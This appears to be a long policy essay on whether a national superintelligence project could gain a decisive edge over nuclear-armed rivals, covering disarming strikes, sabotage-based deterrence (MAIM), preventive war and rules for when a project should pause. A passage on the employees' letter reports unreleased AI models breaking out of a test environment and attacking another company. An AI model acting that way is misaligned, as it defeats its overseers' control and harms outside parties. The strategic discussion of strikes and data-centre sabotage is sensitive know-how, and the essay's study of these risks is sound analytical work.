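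Even economic dominance would do little to change this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together already have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Nuclear deterrence does have limits. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power, because the nuclear power might not risk its cities to keep it.

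Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive even against a nuclear power. He suggests in *Situational Awareness* that the leader could find and destroy the rival's weapons, shoot down any missiles that survived, or stop the rival from launching them.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are hard to find because the oceans are huge and radar barely works under water. Russia and China also carry some missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate both the submarines and the trucks. He also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces.

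AI could help with the search. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and Winter-Levy describes sorting through such data as a proven use of AI. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, warns that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons might together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. An attacker could then destroy some of those forces without being the first to use nuclear weapons.

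Fearon replies that a threatened state has many ways to make the search harder, even if it has no advanced AI. It can build decoys, cover roads with netting or move its launchers more often. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. AI could also help a state hide its weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that would imitate missile submarines and draw pursuers away from the real ones.

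Cold War history partly supports both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. So a state can keep an advantage in tracking submarines for years. But the Navy never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time.

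### Missile defence

An attacker would not need to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike if it could shoot down the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles.

Defending a continent against long-range nuclear missiles is much harder. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can arrive from unexpected directions among cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

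*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend far more than its rival to keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival has to spend far more than the defender.

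This example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold fall, which would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile. At the two space-launch companies he gives figures for, research and overheads make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Some of it could, because design and testing often make up most of the price of specialised components. But a hundredfold fall probably requires something like Aschenbrenner's robot factories.

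A rival could also avoid missile defences. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that Russia is developing nuclear-armed underwater drones and nuclear-powered cruise missiles for this purpose. Fearon adds that a desperate state might smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory in advance. To remove the threat of retaliation, a defence would have to stop these weapons as well as missiles.

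### Disrupting command

Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command system, though also the hardest to assess. A cyberattack wouldn't take years to build, unlike a missile shield.

Fearon responds that states can isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even a successful attack on communications would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real network, since a rival that noticed might think a nuclear attack had begun.

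Some forces can retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that passes launch authority down if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Disrupting such a state's command could cause the retaliation it was supposed to prevent.

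An AI lead could therefore make nuclear forces more dangerous without making them useless. Horowitz (2026) expects that states less confident in their second-strike capability will be more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

### A strike on 100 launchers

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰, so *p* would have to be very close to 1 for a disarming strike to be likely to succeed.

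| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors, the attacker would need to destroy each launcher with a probability of about 0.9999.

Missile defence greatly improves these odds. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten, a strike with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a 61% chance of preventing all retaliation, up from 0.6%. This supports Pimpale's argument that an AI leader could pursue several military projects at once, none of which would have to be perfect. But a submarine carries many warheads, and a defence that stopped 99% of them would have only a 13% chance of stopping all 200 from one submarine.

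The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but if one AI system guided the strike, all the weapons would share its errors. Suppose a rival's deception has a 5% chance of fooling the whole tracking system, and the strike otherwise destroys every launcher. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 95%. But if the deception works, all 100 launchers survive, whereas independent failures would leave about five on average. Firing more weapons wouldn't help, because they would be aimed at the same wrong places.

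The attacker would struggle to find out which calculation applied. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Those trials could use dummy targets, but no one can rehearse the whole operation against a real rival that is trying to hide. Fearon thinks AI might improve simulations, but nobody could easily tell whether their predictions had become more accurate or just more convincing.

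Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a strike would be risking American cities on the accuracy of that report. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that a state with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk.

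How certain a government must be of success before attacking depends on what losses it would accept. Many academic specialists think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter anyone. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who took that view might attack without being certain of success, especially if the alternative looked worse. But a state that expected to lose two cities would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

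### Weapons nobody has thought of

A superintelligence might disarm a rival in a way that no human has considered. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of deactivating nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon objects that an argument can't guide policy if it allows AI any imaginable power. If AI could do anything, racing to build it would make little sense, because no government could be trusted with it.

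Fearon suggests that no intelligence could break the laws of physics, or predict a general's private coin toss without the necessary information. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that the calculations needed to track every nuclear weapon may be impossible even for an extremely advanced computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but a project can't plan around an invention it can't describe. It would have to build and control the superintelligence before finding out whether the invention existed.

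### From software to hardware

The time needed to build equipment matters as much as the quality of the ideas. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace, but the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have begun its first deployment.

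A military that knows how to find submarines still has to put sensors in the ocean. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared them to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Suppose a project has a one-year lead and needs three years to build a network of sensors and interceptors. Its rival will have equally good AI for the last two of those years and can use it to design countermeasures. The rival might start designing them sooner, because thousands of new satellites would be hard to hide. If robot factories cut construction to six months, the leader could finish before the rival caught up, though the rival might still have time to build decoys.

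AI could improve the analysis of existing intelligence much faster and without any visible construction. Winter-Levy thinks this could create a dangerous period in which a state's forces were exposed without its knowledge. A lead of a few months would matter most in intelligence analysis or cyberattacks. But within those months, the leading state would still need weapons in position, procedures it trusted and a president willing to act.

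### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The bombs helped end the war with Japan, and the monopoly gave Western Europe some reassurance against the much larger Soviet army. But it didn't force the Soviet Union to leave Eastern Europe, prevent the blockade of West Berlin or stop Soviet scientists from building a bomb. The Soviet government also rejected a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

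Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't attack the Soviet Union during the US nuclear monopoly partly because they thought the public wouldn't tolerate it, and partly because they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Their military advantage was also limited. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. Because the monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, it is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it had one. It is better evidence that being the only country with a new weapon isn't enough to make a rival obey.

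The Americans did at least learn when their nuclear monopoly had ended, because aircraft with filters collected radioactive material from the Soviet test. Some senior officials still refused to believe the evidence. A rival's first superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, as Modern War Institute points out, so a government that planned to exploit its lead might not know whether it still had one.

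Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, and he thinks it could make a similar offer with superintelligence. But the main agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, came almost two decades after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and kept its own arsenal. The treaty is a better precedent for two great powers limiting other countries than for one of them making the other give up its programme.

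### Getting agreement without force

A project might get what it wanted without disarming anyone, as Amodei hopes his coalition of democracies will. Barnett and Scher list several non-violent methods, including demonstrating AI's abilities, sharing benefits, promising non-aggression, and convincing rivals with evidence that misalignment is dangerous.

Demonstrating a military ability can prompt a rival to counter it. If the United States proved that it could follow a Chinese submarine, China would learn that it had to change how its submarines operated. But the United States could not use the ability to put pressure on China while keeping it secret. A new medicine or a much faster way to build power stations would still be valuable after a demonstration, so it would be a better basis for an offer.

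Aschenbrenner's proposed deal includes a promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs. This avoids threatening the Chinese government's survival, the issue over which that government would be most likely to risk nuclear war. But China would have to give up its own superintelligence project and trust the United States to keep its word after becoming much stronger. Barnett and Scher doubt that technology could make a commitment to share benefits binding. It would help if China's nuclear deterrent still worked, because China could then resist if the United States broke the agreement. A project that wanted a deal might therefore do better not to undermine its rival's deterrent.

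Persuasion could mean showing a rival's scientists real evidence that an AI system had deceived its developers. Both governments might then choose to slow down, which would make the world safer without giving either of them dominance. Persuasion could also mean propaganda and manipulation. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others. But changing people's minds in an experiment is much easier than getting a government to give up a weapon that its survival may depend on. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed.

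Gradual pressure might work better than a single demand. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attacker could weaken a rival in steps, none of them serious enough to justify nuclear war, while using persuasion to influence its decisions. Deterrence offers less protection against this than against invasion. But the attacker would have to judge every step correctly, because the rival might decide at any point that it had lost enough to justify nuclear retaliation.

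### Aiming at one capability

Nuclear deterrence complicates Barnett and Scher's proposal that a project should aim at one specific capability rather than superintelligence. The project would first have to ask how intelligent its AI would need to be to provide that capability, and whether other countries could still retaliate.

Overcoming a nuclear deterrent takes more than one capability. The attacker would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, fixed silos, command systems and any surviving missiles at almost the same time. Several specialised systems might do this with human help, but if Fearon is right about the countermeasures, they would probably fail. A project determined to disarm its rivals might then conclude that it needed superintelligence.

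More modest aims would suit the proposal better. One is to build the AI workforce that Barnett and Scher imagine could make a country much richer, provided that nobody uses it to automate AI research. AI that could replace most office workers could probably also do much of an AI researcher's job, so the project would have to enforce a ban on that use among its own staff. The wealth might buy influence and better defences, but it would leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

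Strong defensive technology is another possible aim, but its effect on a rival depends on what it defends against. Better vaccines or protection from cyberattacks would make the United States safer without weakening China's nuclear deterrent. China would see a nationwide missile shield as a threat to that deterrent, because the shield would be most useful against the few missiles left after an American first strike.

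## What rival states would do before the advantage arrived

If China's leaders expected an American missile shield to defeat their nuclear deterrent, they could try to stop the AI project behind it before the shield worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments would do this, and that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI.

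### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

A rival would have two reasons to fear an American superintelligence project. If the project succeeded, the United States might dominate everyone else, and if it lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger. The rival could respond in steps, first secretly spoiling training runs, then openly launching cyberattacks on data centres, then bombing the data centres or their power supply, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would have much less reason to try for dominance.

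In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the main critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They stress that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke them, agree on a ladder of escalation and eventually inspect one another's data centres.

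MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. The prediction matters more to a national project, because rivals might sabotage it whether or not anyone had recommended MAIM. For the threat of sabotage to deter the project, rivals must be able to see its progress, recognise when that progress has become intolerable and do enough damage to matter. The project's leaders must also believe that the rivals would act.

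### Seeing the danger in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney challenge all four conditions, starting with visibility. A missile launch is easy to see, but a government could hide AI development underground or spread it across many sites. Even if a rival knew where every data centre was, it might not know how dangerous the models inside were.

Leaders might act on bad information. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expect each side to watch the other almost to the point of paranoia and to misread what it sees. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also think well-resourced states can already learn what they need, because security at most AI companies is so lax.

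That reply works better for today's companies than for a national project. Aschenbrenner wants a project largely because it could keep spies out, but the same security would stop China from checking whether it needed to worry. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts the implication that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want the project to reach Security Level 5.

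Inspections could replace some of the spying, but David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that the plan for getting them is circular. Rivals are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Deciding when rivals should act is an even harder problem. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that they should act when a huge number of AI systems are developing the next generation without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a project could approach this point in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Abecassis adds that the change from ordinary AI-assisted programming to an intelligence explosion might happen too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.

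Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague limits can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is obvious, while acceleration in AI research may not be. Even Anthropic and METR, which both had access to internal data, reached different views on whether Anthropic's models had doubled the company's pace of progress, so a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to decide when to attack.

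Abecassis would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily, but enforcing such a limit would also delay useful AI.

### Doing enough damage

Modern AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja think this makes any frontier project vulnerable to attack for now, and that protecting one would take so much time and money that the project would become less competitive. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

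Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotage also has limits. If saboteurs corrupted a training run, the developers could return to an earlier saved version. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

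In the war games Abecassis has watched, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but no attack stopped AI development. The sample is small and the players were guessing about future technology, but the pattern is plausible.

A rival may not need to stop the project, though. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and sabotage delays its project by six months. The remaining six-month lead might be too short for a decisive advantage. Stealing the model weights could have a similar effect, as a defender of MAIM points out in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. But if the United States delayed the Chinese project by six months in return, the lead would go back to 12 months.

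Delaney describes another way to reduce the value of a lead. China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military operations, even if its developers could find nothing wrong with it.

### Believing the threat

A threat to bomb data centres is credible only if the attacker seems willing to accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed nuclear retaliation against some cyberattacks. China might therefore prefer the possibility of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. The public would also see a missile strike as an outrageous response to AI training, which it would regard as ordinary business.

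Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, and they regard an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression. They also think a rival could start with mild sabotage and escalate if the project continued, so it would not have to begin by bluffing about war.

Rehman and colleagues make a different objection, that threatening a government with the loss of its project gives it no reason to stop, because stopping also means giving up the project. But a government that stopped voluntarily would keep its chips and data centres, which could still run commercial AI, and it might get its rival to stop as well. The objection is more convincing if leaders think they can complete a superintelligence before an attack comes, since the superintelligence might be able to block it.

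In December 2025 Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China would sabotage the project and the United States would refuse to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM could fail by causing a war as well as by being ignored.

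Better security could make that war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

### Preventive war

A state starts a preventive war when it expects to become weaker and would rather fight before that happens. The rival might promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could enforce the promise once the balance of power had shifted. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would be especially tempted to start such a war, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

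*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines when AGI might cause such a war. According to Clark's summary of the framework in *Import AI 430* (2025), leaders would consider how power was about to shift, whether an attack would work, what losses it would bring and whether conflict was coming anyway. Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely. This mainly challenges the fourth condition of MAIM, because a project has less reason to fear a threat that rivals probably won't carry out.

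Whether China would have reason to attack an American project depends heavily on how likely it thinks the project is to lead to American domination. Suppose it puts that chance at 20% and expects an attack to halve it. If China considers nuclear war exactly as bad as domination, attacking makes sense only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If China instead puts the chance of domination at 80%, the limit rises to 40 points. If it considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination, these limits fall to 5 and 20 points.

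Rivals are less likely to attack the project while they doubt that it will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take a similar risk if a rival were clearly in an intelligence explosion.

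Taiwan complicates this because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade or invasion could cut off an American project's supply without an attack on the United States itself. It would be more effective against a project that needed several more years of new chips than against one that could finish with the chips it had. China also has reasons to want Taiwan that are unrelated to AI, so Washington might misread its motives. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

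The leading state may be the one most likely to attack. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to use force to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that already had AGI would have less doubt about how powerful the technology was, and might also have better weapons. If an American project succeeded, the United States might therefore attack China's project, although it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly.

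Clark sees a dilemma in these findings. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant seems crazy. Warnings about loss of control pose the same dilemma. A president who believes that a superintelligence could overpower its makers has a reason both to halt the American project and to bomb a Chinese one.

### Whether China is racing

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of them believe it, but technology companies also benefit from policies that treat China as a threat.

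Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. According to Delaney, influential people in China are also more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not react until it is too late to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

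The evidence on the other side is thinner. Rendall and colleagues point to an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The accusations of distillation and the House committee's concerns about the developer Zhipu suggest that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up and that the military may be interested, but companies would also want to keep up for commercial reasons. None of this shows that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

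Rendall and colleagues' conclusion could be wrong, because a secret programme might leave little public evidence. But a government counting on a secret lead would be unlikely to let its best developers publish so many of their model weights.

### What a declared American project would change

An official American project to build superintelligence would give Chinese sceptics a strong reason to reconsider, because Washington would be spending enormous sums on the belief that superintelligence could decide who dominates the world. The announcement would also give rivals a clear event to respond to, which MAIM lacks. China might then start its own race, as expected in a trust dilemma, or prepare to sabotage the American project.

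The United States could try to reassure China. Delaney suggests training the project's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that safeguard. But China would have to verify the training, and American leaders might not want to give up the option of using the AI that way.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and protecting their own facilities so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such protection as a serious escalation.

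Which effect is stronger depends on what China thinks the project can achieve. If China expects progress slow enough to keep up with, well-protected data centres make an attack pointless and should calm both sides. If it expects the project to produce a decisive advantage, the same protection looks like a missile shield, and China has a reason to attack before the protection is complete.

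## When the risk is high enough to stop, and what stopping would lead to

Fear of China would also affect how a national project judged its own risks. Leaders who believed a less careful rival would take the lead if they stopped might carry on despite thinking their own AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. "Too dangerous" means too dangerous compared with the alternatives, so the level of risk at which a project should stop depends on what would happen if it did.

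### A stopping rule

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the project is sure to reach superintelligence first if it continues. Its leaders value their own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If the project's risk of catastrophe is *r*, continuing is worth 1 − *r*.

If stopping lets a rival with a 30% chance of catastrophe win the race, stopping is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Continuing therefore looks better until the project's own risk exceeds 65%. If a verified mutual halt worth 0.8 is available, that limit falls to 20%. The halt is worth less than 1 because it delays the benefits of AI and might end badly. The other rows of the table use the same values.

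| What the leaders expect if they stop | Value of stopping | Highest risk at which continuing looks better |
|---|---:|---:|
| The rival races on with a 60% risk | 0.20 | 80% |
| The rival races on with a 30% risk | 0.35 | 65% |
| A 40% chance that the rival stops too, otherwise it races on with a 30% risk | 0.53 | 47% |
| A mutual halt with a 25% chance of collapse, after which the rival races on with a 30% risk | 0.69 | 31% |
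| A verified mutual halt | 0.80 | 20% |

A project with a 40% risk would continue in the first three cases and stop in the last two, although its own AI would be equally dangerous in all five.

Assuming that the project will certainly win favours continuing. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of winning, that a safe win is worth 1, and that losing is worth 0.35. Continuing is then worth at most 0.74, even if the project's own AI carries no risk. A mutual halt worth 0.8 would be better however small that risk is.

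### How beliefs about the rival can hide the danger

The worse the leaders think a rival's success would be, the more risk they will accept. Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded state considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction, so it would value the rival's success at 0 instead of 0.5. Stopping while the rival continued would then be worth nothing, and the project would continue at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

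Even clear evidence of danger might not change the decision. Suppose new tests raise the project's estimate of its own risk from 30% to 70%, which is above the 65% limit. The rival uses similar methods, so the leaders raise their estimate of its risk to 70% as well. This lowers the value of stopping to 0.15 and raises the limit to 85%. If the leaders always think both projects have the same risk of failure, *r*, stopping alone will never look better, because 1 − *r* is twice as large as 0.5 × (1 − *r*).

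A mutual halt removes this problem, because it is still worth about 0.8 when the same bad news reduces the value of continuing to 0.3. Without that option, a project might collect excellent evidence about alignment and still have no reason to stop.

The project's estimate of what its rival will do therefore needs as much scrutiny as its estimate of its own risk. The estimate of the rival is harder to check, and people whose careers depend on the project have a reason to believe the worst about the rival. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, a project that assumed China would certainly keep racing would accept too much risk before stopping.

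### Fixed limits

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a limit on risk in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is less than one severe core accident in 10,000 years of operation. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. Most of the harm might stay inside the building, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

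Over five years, the benchmark allows a 0.05% chance of an accident. A five-year national project that accepted a 20% risk of catastrophe would be allowing a far worse outcome at 400 times that probability.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar comparison with a bridge, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He says that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

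If an AI project with a 1% risk of catastrophe stopped because of a 0.05% limit, and a rival with a 30% risk took over, the limit would have made a catastrophe much more likely. Risk limits for bridges and reactors don't have this problem, because closing a bridge doesn't send everyone over a worse one, and refusing to license a reactor doesn't cause another country to build a more dangerous one.

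A fixed limit does have the advantage that leaders can't raise it by thinking worse of their rival, and they can choose it before they are under pressure. A project could combine the two approaches. It would have to slow down and seek an agreement when the risk reached a low fixed limit, and would use the comparison with the rival only to decide whether to give up its lead. This would work only if the project could recognise that it had reached the limit, and nobody can yet estimate the risk from a new AI system the way engineers estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts.

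Other countries would suffer in a catastrophe but would not share in an American victory, so they might set a different limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a third country values a safe American success and a safe Chinese one equally, at 0.5 each. If stopping means that China races on with a 30% risk, the third country wants the American project to continue only if its risk is also below 30%. American leaders would accept a risk of up to 65%, and the difference comes entirely from their preference for winning. If a mutual halt worth 0.8 were available, the third country would want the American project to stop even if its AI were perfectly safe.

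Nuclear power has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only the Soviet government decided how safe the Chernobyl reactor needed to be, but the fallout reached much of Europe. A national AI project would decide how safe its AI needed to be on behalf of everyone.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated research might make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

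The letter appeared about a week after the news that unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people are worried, but it doesn't show much about what most employees think.

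Its signatories believe each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the situation in the first two rows of the table. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position the same way.

Soares thought the letter was far too mild because better security and oversight would not be enough to control a superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording let people sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger. The wording also left open when anyone should slow down and by how much.

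Pachocki has since gone further, saying that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hopes the companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

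### Thresholds for slowing down

In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers from that work to safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI.

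They think thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever accelerate dangerously can accept a rule that applies only if it does.

The full report from the Institute for Progress gives examples of possible thresholds, though Fist, Khan and their co-authors say they are not actual proposals:

- AI capabilities improve faster than a set rate.
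- An AI system develops an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- Someone can use AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set amount spent on commercially available equipment.
- A misaligned system does badly enough in a company's tests, or causes more than a set amount of harm.

Each of these conditions concerns the AI rather than the rival, so a project's opinion of China couldn't keep it from seeing that it had crossed one. But most still need a numerical threshold. The last is also a poor guide to an irreversible catastrophe if it depends on harm that has already happened. Crossing a threshold would lead the government to consider moving resources, which is much less than a halt. Fist, Khan and their co-authors say that AI might still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than it does today.

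Amodei has proposed a mandatory waiting period, a limit that needs no estimate of risk. His September essay called for a slowdown but gave no timetable, computing limit or common measure, according to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* (2026). By the end of November he was giving specific figures. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

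Even if research and training took no time, a 90-day wait between generations of models would allow only about four generations a year, each building the next. A 14-day wait would allow 26. The longer wait would therefore slow an intelligence explosion, though it would not ensure that people used the time well or that any generation was safe.

### A pause within the lead

A project that reached a threshold would have options between continuing at full speed and giving up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that developers' choices change the risk of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

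Suppose the project has a 40% risk, well below its 65% limit. A pause would reduce the risk to 25% but give the rival a 10% chance of taking the lead. Pausing is worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.71, while continuing is worth 0.6. Pausing is better unless the chance of losing the lead exceeds 37.5%. A project that considered only whether to continue or give up would miss this option.

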